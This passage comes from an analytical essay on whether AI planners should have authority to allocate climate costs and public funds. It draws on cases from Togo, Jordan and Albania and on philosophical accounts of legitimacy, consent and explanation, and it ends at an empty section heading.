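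Goals and means are hard to separate in burden-sharing. Whether to count past emissions seems to be a question about fundamental goals, which Sætra would leave to people. The start year for counting them seems more technical, but moving it to 1990 cuts A's bill by about $9bn. A planner that controlled only the technical settings could therefore decide much of what governments argue about.

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr defended a narrower kind of delegation, arguing that US agencies could lawfully use machine learning to decide individual cases and even to make some rules. They reasoned partly that officials have to specify mathematically what the system should optimise, so humans still choose its purpose. Courts could still review the outcome. In later work with Alicia Lai, Coglianese added that such systems should be compared with human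 officials as they are, including their fatigue and prejudices.

César Hidalgo, a physicist who studies economies, proposed in 2018 to give every citizen a software agent that votes on laws in that person's name. Citizens would choose the algorithm and could overrule it. Machines would make many decisions, but no single machine would have authority over everybody, and each person would still have one vote. In simulation terms, Hidalgo would delegate to party agents and have no planner.

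Some researchers who welcome AI in politics oppose letting it make binding decisions. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) study software that summarises what a population thinks. They hope it will help people find common ground, but count binding decisions among its "dangerously misguided uses". They argue that a population has no fixed collective will for software to detect, only several reasonable representations of it, which depend on the procedure used. A defender of delegation could reply that elections also produce one of several reasonable results, and people accept those as binding. But elections bind people because of who holds them and who may vote, and an AI would need a similar source of authority.

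### An arbiter without a country

A negotiator's job is to get a good deal for one side. A planner agent has no voters to please or steel industry to protect, so it has no reason of its own to favour one country over another. This is an advantage over a committee whose members come from the countries that will pay or receive the money.

Impartiality does not settle which criterion to use. B's bill differs by almost $19bn depending on whether it is based on past emissions or national income, and an impartial arbiter still has to choose between them. People can also be impartial arbiters. Governments have often let judges or arbitrators from other countries settle their borders, so a wish for impartiality is a reason to want a neutral arbiter, but not necessarily an AI.

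The companies that build the planner may have interests even if the planner does not. Panagopoulou (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and democracy*, notes that a few technology companies control almost every stage of AI development, from computing infrastructure to training data. A country with no such company could reasonably regard a planner built abroad as a foreign official. Inspecting the planner would help if it maximises a published formula, but would help less if it is a language model, because researchers have to discover a language model's leanings by testing.

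### The same rule for like cases

Human judgement varies more than most organisations realise. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company whose underwriters priced the same cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters' prices to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. A fixed formula would have given identical cases the same price.

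A trained planner can be just as consistent. The planner in the 2022 Democratic AI experiments made the same division for any two groups with the same endowments and contributions, whoever the players were. Language models are less consistent because their answers can vary between runs and with the wording of the question.

Consistent treatment is only as good as the data describing each case. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* summarises Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi's study of SISFOH, the Peruvian system that classifies households by poverty to determine eligibility for social support. They argue that such a system must first turn complicated lives into data, and that this affects whom the state regards as deserving. Two households with the same database entries receive the same treatment even if one is caring for a sick relative whom no entry mentions, a difference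 that a caseworker who visited both might notice.

A formula's errors are also more consistent than those of human officials. If ten officials each misjudge a few families, the mistakes are scattered, and a family that one official turns away may do better with another. If a formula treats an old car as a sign of wealth, every poor family with an old car loses out. But someone who spots the pattern can correct all the cases at once, provided outsiders can see enough of the formula to spot it.

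Consistency probably matters less among countries than among households. There are fewer than 200 countries, nearly all of them are unusual in some way, and governments already watch closely for signs that another country got a better deal.

### Speed and more data

Panagopoulou finds it difficult to imagine managing complex modern societies without algorithms, because algorithms process more information than people can. But she adds that the data are neither neutral nor equally accessible, and that few people have the skills, resources and time to use them. When climate burdens are allocated, better data could establish how much carbon was emitted in making an imported car, but no amount of data would settle whether the driver or the steelmaker should be held responsible for it.

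Speed matters most once people have agreed on the allocation rule. Caribbean governments already let a model determine some of the payments they receive. They buy cover from a regional insurance facility, which estimates a storm's cost from measurements such as wind speed and pays within 14 days, without waiting for a damage inspection. A storm can do great damage without reaching the level that triggers a payment, but governments accept that risk because money that arrives late is worth much less after a hurricane.

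In the climate talks, however, software that divides a bill in a second saves very little time, because slow calculation was not why the delegations at COP31 failed to agree.

### Breaking a deadlock

The argument from deadlock is the best of the five, because delay can cost both sides more than the amount in dispute. Suppose A insists on dividing the $100bn bill by national income, B insists on past emissions, and every year of delay makes the bill 10% larger. Giving the criteria equal weight today would cost A $52bn and B $44bn. A would pay about $54bn if it held out and won completely after two years, and B would pay about $47bn if it did so after three. In a dispute that lasts three years, even the winner would have done better by accepting the compromise at the start.

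A binding arbiter could get A and B out of this, as the automatic formula did for Congress after 1929. But a human arbitrator or a coin toss between the two rules could do the same. An AI improves on a coin toss only if its allocations are better, and both sides would have to believe that in advance.

A and B would also have to agree to be bound by the result, and they could deadlock again over that. Once a planner's objective is public, each can run the software to see what it would pay. They would then argue about the objective as fiercely as they used to argue about the shares. They might sign more readily if the likely result were hidden, but a finance ministry would be unlikely to accept an unknown share of a bill that large unless the agreement also set a maximum.

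Congress could impose its formula because it had the power to legislate for every state. No body has that power over countries' climate spending, so a government that dislikes its share can refuse to pay, as governments do now.

### Togo: finding the poor by phone

In 2020, Togo needed to get cash to people who had lost income in the pandemic, but it had no register of who was poor. Its programme, Novissi, first paid informal workers in and around the capital, identified by the occupation on their voter records. To reach poor rural areas, the government then worked with the charity GiveDirectly and a team of researchers. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes the method they used.

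The researchers used satellite images and survey data to estimate which of the country's nearly 400 cantons were poorest, and the programme concentrated on the 100 poorest. They then surveyed thousands of phone users about their living conditions and trained a model to predict a person's daily spending from records of calls, texts, data use and mobile payments. Residents of the 100 cantons who registered by phone qualified if the model estimated that they spent less than $1.25 a day. People, not the model, chose the aim of reaching the poorest, the cut-off and the size of the payments.

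Aiken and colleagues checked the predictions against surveys and focused on errors of exclusion, meaning poor people whom the programme would miss. The phone method made 4 to 21% fewer of these errors than the geographic options the government was considering. It made 9 to 35% more than methods that need a full national register of households, but this comparison was hypothetical because Togo had no such register and would have needed a long time to build one.

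Even so, the method missed roughly half of the poorest people it was meant to find. The surveys showed how common such mistakes were but not which of the other rejected applicants had been wrongly turned down. People without phones could not apply in the usual way. The programme took complaints by telephone, but the estimate combined hundreds of patterns in phone use, so rejected applicants had no single wrong entry to dispute, such as a tractor they did not own, and no easy way to prove that they were poorer than estimated.

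### Jordan: ranking households

Jordan's government runs a cash transfer programme through its National Aid Fund, with World Bank financing. Officials set basic conditions for eligibility, and an algorithm then ranks the households that meet them using 57 indicators of their circumstances. The budget determines how far down the ranking the money goes. The Bank's general argument for such systems is that a limited budget does more good if it reaches the poorest people first.

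Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, investigated the programme in *Automated Neglect* (2023), largely by interviewing people who had applied. The group argues that two of the indicators, household electricity and water use, are poor signs of wealth, since a family in a badly insulated home with old appliances may use more electricity because it is poor. Some families believed that a car they needed for work had counted against them. The method also favours larger households but counts only Jordanian citizens. Jordanian women cannot pass their nationality to their children, so a mother with a foreign husband can appear to have a smaller family than she does.

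That last problem came from a human decision, which the software merely applied to everybody. The same is partly true of the others, because people chose the indicators. Households could complain to the Fund, but they had trouble contesting a ranking without knowing all the indicators or how much each one counted. The pattern became visible only when an outside organisation compared many families' stories.

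Human Rights Watch prefers benefits that go to everyone in a broad group, such as all children or all old people. This avoids most errors of exclusion but costs much more or pays each person less. A government that uses an algorithm still has to make this trade-off, although a precise-looking ranking may make it easier to forget that it did.

### Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system with the face of an actor in traditional dress, as a member of his cabinet. Diella had begun that January as a chatbot that helped people obtain state documents. According to The Journal's *Albania appoints 'corruption-free' AI-generated 'minister' to oversee public tenders*, the government promised that Diella would take all decisions on public tenders and make the process entirely free of corruption. Rama also promised speed and full transparency.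 Fortune (2025) reported that parliament approved the cabinet's programme with 82 votes out of 140 while the opposition boycotted the vote.

The Express Tribune (2025) noted that the government had given no details of human oversight or of safeguards against manipulation. A decree did make Rama responsible for creating and operating Diella. Channels TV quoted a philosopher who feared that nobody would remain accountable and that a machine offering the "right" answer would prevent deliberation.

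More than a year later, Diella did not have the power that Rama had announced. In a speech during the 2027 budget discussions, which the government's Media and Information Agency published as *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he said that work on the new electronic procurement system was ready to begin. Diella is supposed to gather information about each company from more than 40 public registers. It is also supposed to supervise how officials write specifications, set price limits and evaluate bids, but humans are still meant to make the decisions.

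The timetable for bringing AI into procurement is unclear. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* gives the aim as autumn of the following year at the latest, while a headline in Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) reports that the economy minister promised it within the autumn.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the presidential decrees that concerned Diella, the virtual minister. On 8 October 2026 a majority of the judges refused, but on grounds that leave Diella with no powers of its own. They held that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, as Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026) reports. The full decision, which followed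 a month later, found that the decrees had not created a new ministry, according to Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026). 24 Orë's *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026) describes Diella in its headline as an AI platform, not an official.

The people around the system have caused more trouble than the software. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. The suspect contracts do not include Diella's development, and the investigation was still under way in August. Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026) reports that police that month arrested a businessman whom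 prosecutors call a central figure in the scheme.

A program cannot take bribes, but the official who writes its specifications or controls its data can. Appeals protect people only if they can use them safely. IntelliNews also reports that prosecutors suspect a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death to make him withdraw his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but by August it had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

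Even if the system works, its effect will be hard to measure. According to Rama's figures, the share of procurement procedures without open competition fell from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% in 2025, before any AI evaluated a bid. A low share in 2028 would therefore be weak evidence that Diella had reduced corruption.

### From households to countries

The best evidence for delegation comes from Togo, where conditions were favourable. The government had settled the goal, the alternatives were poor, and researchers could check each prediction against people's reports of their own spending. A survey can show that the model misclassified a poor farmer as comfortable, but there is no comparable way to check a country's fair share of a climate bill, such as whether B should have paid $41bn instead of $44bn. Engineers could test whether a planner had followed its objective, but they would have no way to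 measure whether the objective was right.

None of the three systems began as a simulation. Togo's model learned from the phone records and survey answers of real Togolese people, a few weeks or months before the programme applied it to others in the country. A planner trained in a sandbox would instead learn from invented countries before being used on real ones. The nearest precedent is the planner by Koster and colleagues, which worked with real people after training on simulated players, but the game was low-stakes and the simulated players closely imitated people like them.

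Countries would also have more opportunity to influence the result than the Togolese did. Few Togolese could have known in advance that their calling habits would affect their eligibility, but governments compile the emission inventories and income statistics that a planner would use, and they would know exactly which figures raised their bills.

In all three cases, a national government was distributing money it already controlled. A household that Jordan's algorithm rejects can complain but cannot veto the programme, whereas a large country that dislikes its climate bill can refuse to pay. Delegation therefore looks more feasible for dividing a fund that donors have already filled than for raising the money. The loss and damage fund could try a formula on part of its $342m without asking any treasury to accept an open-ended bill.

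## The case against: an AI lacks the authority to allocate

Suppose the loss and damage fund lets an AI divide part of its money, and country C receives much less than it asked for. When C's government asks why it should accept the result, the fund's board replies that the AI measures need more accurately than any committee could. Opponents of machine allocation think this reply doesn't answer the question even if it is true, because C was asking who had the right to decide.

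Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, illustrate the difference with a friend who is bad with money. You might invest the friend's savings far better than the friend does, but that doesn't entitle you to take over the account. The objection to machine allocation applies the same thought to countries and citizens:

1. An allocation binds parties that disagree with it.
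2. Binding them requires authority, meaning a right to decide for others. (Many writers call this right legitimacy.)
3. Authority comes from the parties' consent, from their equal control over the decision, or from a procedure that makes the decision-maker answer to them.
4. An AI's output has none of these by itself, however good the allocation is.
5. An AI's output therefore has no authority by itself to bind anyone.

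The first premise is hard to deny for burden-sharing. Country A would divide the hypothetical $100bn climate bill by territorial emissions, country B by past emissions and country C by national income. Whichever of the four rules is chosen, at least two of the three countries would have preferred another.

That premise is false for an AI that only explores or recommends, since nobody has to do what it proposes, but people must be able to reject its proposals in practice. If a planner sent the fund's board proposals for all 176 pending requests and the board met for three eight-hour days, it would have about eight minutes for each. If the board approved nearly everything at that speed, the planner would in effect be making the decisions.

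The fourth premise includes the words "by itself" because people might be able to lend an AI their own authority. Philosophers disagree most about the third premise, because some think good results can also confer authority.

### Rule by algorithm

Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) presents the best-known version of the objection. Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms shape and limit how people take part in decisions. He argues that a legitimate procedure must let people participate in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by making both harder.

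Danaher borrowed the structure of his argument from the philosopher David Estlund's discussion of epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If good outcomes make a government legitimate, and some people are better at finding them, those people should apparently rule. Estlund rejected that conclusion because he thought power needs a justification that the people subject to it can understand and could reasonably accept, and superior knowledge may not provide one. Danaher replaced the experts with algorithms and suggested that algorithms are even more likely to fail this test.

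Danaher uses Amazon's warehouses as an example of how it could happen. The company's software puts each item wherever there is a free shelf, so very different products sit side by side. Workers know that this saves space, but they can't find anything without the software's directions. Danaher fears that governments could end up in a similar position through a series of individually sensible steps.

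He thinks citizens need to know more than a system's general purpose. They should be able to examine the factors behind a tax-audit algorithm's choices, though not every line of code. Telling B that a planner divides the climate bill "according to responsibility" would be of little use. B needs to know that the planner counts emissions only from 1990, because that choice raises B's bill.

Danaher holds a mixed view of legitimacy, in which both procedures and results matter, and he doesn't conclude that governments should get rid of such systems. He accepts that algorithms might catch more tax evaders or treat minorities with less bias than officials do. On this view, a large enough benefit could outweigh a loss of understanding. His argument is also weaker against simple rules than against neural networks. For example, the one-line formula that Koster and colleagues wrote to imitate their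 planner is easier to understand than most tax codes.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity isn't a problem in itself. A secretive government is illegitimate because its secrecy leads it to violate the public's rights and its own obligations. Algorithms don't seem to have such obligations, so standards designed for human rulers apply to them with less force. Volkov concludes only that critics of rule by algorithm need a different argument, not that such rule is legitimate.

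One such argument starts with the people who design, deploy and use the system. Stone and Mittelstadt locate the power in these people, and they certainly have obligations. If a finance ministry owes taxpayers an explanation and adopts a planner that makes explanation impossible, the ministry has failed in its duty, whatever is true of the planner.

### The duty to explain

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, asks three questions about any use of power: what the power is for, how its holders use it, and who they are. Showing that an AI allocates perfectly would answer only the first question. He reserves "legitimacy" for the second, which concerns procedure, and "authority" for the third.

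Lazar adds a publicity requirement. Reasonably competent members of a community must be able to find out whether those who govern them are following proper procedures and have the right to govern. In his example, a town's computer secretly picks 100 residents to fine people for littering, tells only them, and keeps no record. When one of them orders you to pick up some litter, nothing distinguishes the order from a stranger's. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give these residents authority and failed.

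A decision-maker owes an explanation to the whole community as well as to the person affected. If a secret process happened to give C the right grant, C might have nothing to complain about, but the fund's other members would. They have a claim to control how the fund uses its power, even when it uses that power well.

Lazar asks for an explanation of which rules the system applied, what evidence it used, whether a small change in the data would have altered the result, and who made the choices behind it, but not for a full technical account of the model. Such explanations can expose a bad rule. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, they revealed that an automated system had been improperly averaging people's incomes.

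One objection is that accuracy matters more than transparency, since most patients would take a drug that works for unknown reasons over a weaker one that doctors understand. Lazar answers that opacity is often tolerable in medicine because trials can verify that the drug works, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. In climate burden-sharing, however, no trial can verify A's fair share, B has little reason to trust a planner built in A, and every dollar that one country avoids paying falls on another.

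Human motives are often obscure too, but Lazar replies that institutions can explain a decision without examining anyone's motives, by giving the procedure, the evidence and the stated rationale. He thinks algorithmic systems could meet the same standard, and in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) he argues that power exercised through algorithms can be acceptable if its aims, its procedures and those who hold it are acceptable. His objection is therefore to unexplained and unauthorised planners, and it does not rule out all others.

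### Equal control and somebody to answer

Revel and Pénigaud draw on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that a democratic state needs a system of control in which citizens share equally. A ballot makes this equality visible. Voters decide for themselves how to turn their views into a mark on paper, and everybody knows each paper counts once. If a language model reads a million written opinions and proposes a budget, no voter can confirm that it gave each opinion the same weight.

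An agent may stand for C in a simulation, but C's people didn't choose it and can't instruct or dismiss it. Even if it pursues C's interests skilfully, C has no more control over the result than a defendant has over a trial when the prosecution picked the defence lawyer.

Citizens also need to be able to contest a decision afterwards. Pettit and the philosopher Christian List argue that a company, church or state can be held to account because it maintains a coherent position that others can question. Revel and Pénigaud think language models lack such a position, since they can produce plausible reasons for almost anything. People rationalise too, but an official who misapplies a principle can lose their job or face a court.

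Better models might become more consistent, which would weaken the first half of this argument but not the second. Dismissing an AI planner doesn't punish it, and its owner would pay any fine. Only the people who chose the planner and can replace it can therefore be held accountable.

Revel and Pénigaud worry that an AI planner could become harder to replace as AI improves. Voters can withdraw power from a government because they think they are competent to judge it. If they came to regard the planner as far wiser than any human, nobody would seem qualified to overrule it, and voters who had granted it power conditionally would defer to it blindly.

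Officials can also act as a check from inside government. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on its officials' capacity to disagree and resist, and that the founders of the United States counted on such friction to restrain power. Supporters of binding allocation see this friction as deadlock and want to remove it, and they have a point when delay leaves everybody worse off. But a clerk who refuses to collect an unlawful tax also causes delay, and no clerk could refuse if software both set and collected the tax.

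### Countries and consent

The objection changes somewhat when the parties are states. A parliament can bind the people who voted against it, but obligations between states usually rest on consent. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it unless that state agrees. Customary law and the UN Security Council can bind states in other ways, but neither has produced a formula for dividing climate costs.

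A planner for the world's climate bill would therefore need the agreement of each government it billed. No global electorate exists that could authorise the planner without their consent, and nobody has settled what one would look like. When A, B and C voted on the bill in the earlier example, counting people and counting countries produced different winners.

Consent between states is also less fair than it sounds. Stone and Mittelstadt note that valid consent must be informed and voluntary, and that it isn't voluntary if the person has no reasonable alternative. They are writing about people who need a loan or a school place, and point out that the poor have the fewest alternatives. The same applies to countries. Country A can refuse a fund's planner and lose little, while country C has to accept the planner or go without the money, so C's signature would be weaker evidence of consent than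 A's.

A government that its citizens never chose may also sign a treaty on their behalf, and international law generally treats its signature as binding. A philosopher who traces authority to individual people will object that these citizens never authorized the treaty, but that objection applies to every treaty such governments sign, whether or not an AI was involved.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that people tend to accept rules when they recognise the institutions that make them as speaking for them, and when the rules are explained in forms familiar from their own politics. Since these institutions and forms differ between countries, Abiri concludes that no single design will be recognised everywhere. For example, a ruling that lawyers in one country consider properly reasoned may seem foreign and machine-made in another.

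### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz most directly challenged the third premise. On his "service conception", authority exists to help people do what they already have reason to do. On this view, a party has authority over people, even without their consent, if they would act better on their own reasons by following its instructions than by relying on their own judgement.

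Suppose A sincerely wants to pay its fair share. Its own estimates, which its treasury influences, are $12bn too low on average, while an impartial planner is typically off by $4bn. A would come closer to paying what it owes by following the planner. On Raz's account, that is a strong case for the planner's authority over A on this question, whether or not A agreed to it.

Stone and Mittelstadt count Raz among those who base legitimacy on achieving the right ends, and they use the case of the reckless friend to argue that such theories leave something out. A follower of Raz can answer that his later work adds a condition that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself. Adults have a strong interest in running their own finances, even badly, but a country's interest in setting its own climate bill is weaker because the rest of the world bears the consequences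 of its mistakes.

The more serious problem is that nobody can measure how far an estimate is from A's fair share. Raz's test could support letting an AI decide questions where success is measurable, such as which households are poor, but it helps little in choosing between past emissions and national income.

Raz's account also suits disputes in which any settlement is better than none. He used the example of two people who refer their quarrel to an arbitrator. The ruling replaces the reasons it was based on, and reopening the argument afterwards would defeat the purpose. If countries A and B would both gain by ending a harmful deadlock, each has reason to follow a planner that the other will also follow. But B has no such reason if A will ignore the planner. The planner's authority would then depend on both countries' willingness to follow it, and the easiest way to find out whether they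 are willing is to ask them.

### Procedure and quality together

Results play a smaller role in Estlund's own theory. He thinks democratic decisions have authority because they come from a procedure that is acceptable to all reasonable points of view and tends to do better than chance. The quality of decisions can help to choose among acceptable procedures, but it can't make an unacceptable one acceptable, so in his view being right doesn't give anyone authority over others.

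This theory is a good defence of using AI to make recommendations. If a simulation helps a parliament notice a loophole in a tax schedule, the parliament makes better decisions and its members still cast the votes. The theory could even imply that a government that refuses useful advice exercises its authority badly.

To have the authority to allocate, an AI would have to be part of a procedure that every reasonable party could accept. A country could reasonably object to a planner built by a company in one of the other countries involved, or to one trained on data that hardly covered its own poorest regions. Inspections, a choice of suppliers and better data might eventually meet these objections. Until they do, the AI would lack this authority even if it scored well on measures of performance.

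Danaher's mixed view is more permissive because it allows trade-offs. Giving up some understanding seems reasonable when money must reach flooded villages within days, but less so for an annual bill that negotiators have years to discuss.

### Lending authority to a planner

Another reply is that, even if all five steps are correct, they show only that an AI's output lacks authority "by itself". A vote or a treaty might still give it authority, just as paper becomes a banknote when a central bank issues it.

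Stone and Mittelstadt consider three ways to give automated systems this backing. They think consent can work when little is at stake. "Public reason", which means justifying power by arguments that no reasonable citizen would reject, suits basic constitutional questions but does not settle detailed design choices, such as how many mistakes of each kind to tolerate. They are most hopeful about democratic authorisation, in which citizens have equal influence over who receives power and what limits apply.

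Voters needn't settle technical questions for this to work. Legislatures let insurers set premiums without approving each one, but require them to hold enough capital and forbid them to discriminate. A parliament could treat a planner the same way. Citizens' influence is never completely equal in practice, so Stone and Mittelstadt regard the resulting legitimacy as a matter of degree.

The limits would have to be tight, because an instruction to divide the $100bn bill "fairly" would leave the politically difficult choice to the planner. If governments fixed equal weights for past emissions and income and let the planner move each country's share by at most $2bn to reflect new data, A would owe between about $50bn and $54bn. This narrower mandate would leave the planner far less to decide and give A's parliament a clear idea of what it was approving.

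*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) starts from constitutional AI, a method Anthropic developed for training a model to follow a written set of principles. Abiri argues that a company's principles lack public authority, so citizens should help write them through citizens' assemblies, hearings and online consultations. All the most advanced models in a jurisdiction would have to follow the resulting constitution. This would make a planner's general aims public, but it would do less to explain a particular ruling, because the model's reasoning from principle to decision could remain obscure. Abiri calls the proposal a thought experiment.

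Treaties already bind governments to decisions they haven't individually approved. Parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, can tighten its schedules for existing controlled substances by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The change binds every party, including those that voted against it. Each accepted this procedure when it joined.

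A climate treaty could go further and let a planner's allocation take effect unless the parties reject it. Under a similar rule, World Trade Organization members adopt a ruling on a trade dispute unless all of them, including the winner, agree not to. A lower threshold, such as a two-thirds vote to reject, would make it easier to stop a bad allocation without letting one unhappy country block the rest.

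Both precedents involve human decision-makers, and both depend on states continuing to cooperate. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body until, in December 2019, the body had too few members to hear new cases. The United States has also left the Paris Agreement twice, most recently in January 2026. A treaty could give a planner authority over A, but probably not for long if A came to think the planner was treating it badly.

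Authorisation is the most complete answer for an AI that makes decisions, because it supplies what is missing according to the fourth premise. The authority still belongs to the governments or voters who grant it. They must be able to change the planner's mandate, hear appeals and withdraw the authority, and somebody must be accountable for the results.

### Whether AI would make decisions easier to question

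AI might also help meet the demand for explanations. Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance, argues that it could make government bureaucracy "scrutable", since a system can record and explain its reasoning at greater length than any official has time for. An applicant to a climate fund could ask why it received $12m and get a detailed answer within seconds.

In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, the economist James Broughel (2026) replies that this confuses the reasons an agency gives with the reasons it acted on. If officials' incentives stay the same, AI will make their justifications look better without improving their decisions. Caputo calls this possibility "scrutability theater" and agrees that legal reforms are probably necessary.

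Broughel's example is the US procedure that lets the public comment on proposed regulations. It can work well. When the Government Accountability Office surveyed 52 programme offices, almost all reported that comments had led to some substantive change in final rules. A detailed comment used to take expertise and money, which suggested that the sender had something at stake. AI lets people produce such comments with little of either. Officials may therefore start to discount them all, which would give people with real knowledge less reason to write. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fabricated, even before modern language models made plausible ones easy to produce.

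A climate fund could face the same problem on both sides, since every applicant could submit an expert-sounding account of its needs and the planner could answer each with an equally polished refusal. Caputo responds that legislatures, courts and the public can also use AI to check what agencies tell them.

One advantage of simulation is that anyone with access to the planner can rerun a decision with a single fact changed, which is impossible with a minister's decision. If the planner's explanation for C's small grant is C's low exposure score, C can raise the score, run the planner again and see whether the grant increases. If the grant stays the same, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. A fund could require its planner to pass many such tests before relying on its explanations.

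These tests are most useful for recommendations, because people can find a false explanation before acting on them. They also make it easier to challenge a planner whose decisions are binding. But they only improve how the planner uses its power. In Lazar's terms, they leave open the question of who gave it that power, which would also apply to an unelected official who gave excellent explanations.

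### What people say they would accept

Social scientists often study legitimacy by asking people whether they consider a decision legitimate. The answers matter, since governments find it hard to enforce rules that most people reject. But believing that someone has the right to rule doesn't give them that right. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that the energy company Enron had a good reputation until its fraud became public. They expect people to make similar mistakes about automated systems, which can seem objective because they use a lot of data and become familiar because people encounter them every day.

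Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich tested reactions to an actual allocation problem in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020). In their online experiment, each of 572 participants read about one of three ways to distribute the European Union's annual budget: politicians decide, an AI decides, or the two decide together. Participants then rated how much say citizens had (input legitimacy), the quality of the process (throughput legitimacy), and whether the decisions would achieve their goals and be welcome (output legitimacy).

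| Aspect | Politicians alone compared with the mixed arrangement | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' say | Politicians rated higher | Rated lowest |
| Process | No difference found | Rated lowest |
| Results | No difference found | Rated lowest |

The researchers had expected participants to rate the mixed arrangement of politicians and an AI below politicians alone on both the process and how much say citizens have. Participants rated it lower only on citizens' say. They were judging a description, and none of them stood to lose a farm subsidy or a regional grant.

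People can be more favourable to AI decision-makers when the question is narrower. In a 2020 study by Theo Araujo and colleagues, 958 people in the Netherlands considered specific decisions in health, justice and the media. They often rated an AI's decisions as highly as a human expert's or higher, though they were worried about automated decisions in general. However, a diagnosis differs from a budget because most patients want the doctor to be right and don't expect to vote on the answer.

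Later work supports the distinction between advising and deciding. Tessa Haesevoets and colleagues, in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (2024), ran three studies in the United Kingdom. Respondents wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts, and preferred it to advise rather than decide alone.

Opinion also varies widely between countries. In a 2021 survey of 2,769 people in 11 countries, researchers at Spain's IE University asked about replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm. Just over half of the Europeans were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain, but 69% of respondents in the United Kingdom were against. An international planner that relied on public acceptance would start with majority support in Spain but not in the United Kingdom.

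Human involvement can raise acceptance even where it doesn't improve the decision. Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin (2022) asked people to rate many short descriptions of public decisions that varied in importance, oversight and error. Putting a human in charge of an algorithm made its decisions seem more legitimate, even when they were likely to contain significant errors. The effect was greatest for high-stakes decisions such as parole. A fund might gain the same apparent legitimacy from a board that approves its AI planner's proposals without reading them.

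Legal form can have a similar effect. Abiri describes a study in China in which respondents saw a policy as more legitimate when it was presented as lawful, even when the policy was online censorship and legality did not include guaranteed rights or independent courts. Fair treatment and a chance to be heard had a larger effect. A planner with published rules and an official seal could therefore gain some acceptance fairly easily, before anyone had given it the right to decide.

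## Whether a model's settings decide the answer before it runs

People may also accept a simulated allocation because it looks like a measurement. Suppose a planner agent divides the $100bn climate bill and gives country C a larger share than its delegates expected, and the modellers say this was the best division in the simulation. Critics who care about fairness would reply that the run only turned its builders' value judgements into numbers. The builders had already decided how much a dollar matters to a poor person, how much future people count and which countries to group together.

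One way to test the objection is to check whether someone could have worked out the result by hand from a single setting. If so, the simulation has added little.

### Negishi weights

The clearest case is a set of weights that many regional climate-economy models use. These models assume that a dollar matters less to people who have more. If a person's utility is the logarithm of income $c$, an extra dollar adds $1/c$. That is 0.0005 for someone in C, on $2,000 a year, and 0.00002 for someone in A, on $50,000. The dollar counts 25 times as much in C, so a planner that maximises total utility and can move money will transfer it from A to C until incomes are equal.

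Modellers who don't want this result multiply each person's utility by a weight, named after the economist Takashi Negishi. If the weight equals the person's income $c$, an extra dollar is worth $c \times 1/c = 1$ everywhere, and moving it from A to C no longer raises the total. But the welfare of a person in A then counts 25 times as much as the welfare of a person in C. In general, an extra dollar is worth $c^{-\eta}$ before weighting and the weight is $c^{\eta}$, where $\eta$ measures how quickly money loses its value as people get richer. The calculation above uses $\eta = 1$. RICE sets it at 1.5, which would raise the ratio from 25 to 125.

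The modellers run the model twice, as Stanton (2010) explains in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*. The first run has no weights and no transfers between regions. They use its results to calculate a weight for every region in every period, then run the model again with those weights fixed.

*Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2025) names RICE, MERGE, REMIND and WITCH as well-known models that use such weights, and gives the modellers' reasons. The weights make the outcome of a competitive market easy to compute, because Negishi had proved that maximising a suitably weighted sum of utilities reproduces it. They also prevent transfers that modellers considered politically unrealistic, and they produce the same carbon price everywhere, which cuts emissions at the lowest total monetary cost. One team, which Stanton quotes, feared that climate change would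 otherwise be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment".

These reasons are respectable for a model meant to imitate markets, but weaker for one used to recommend who should do what. The 2010 version of RICE doesn't let money move between regions, so the weights aren't needed to prevent transfers. Stanton also thinks most people who use the results have never heard of the weights, partly because modellers describe them in phrases such as "equalising the shadow price of capital".

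### How burdens change without the weights

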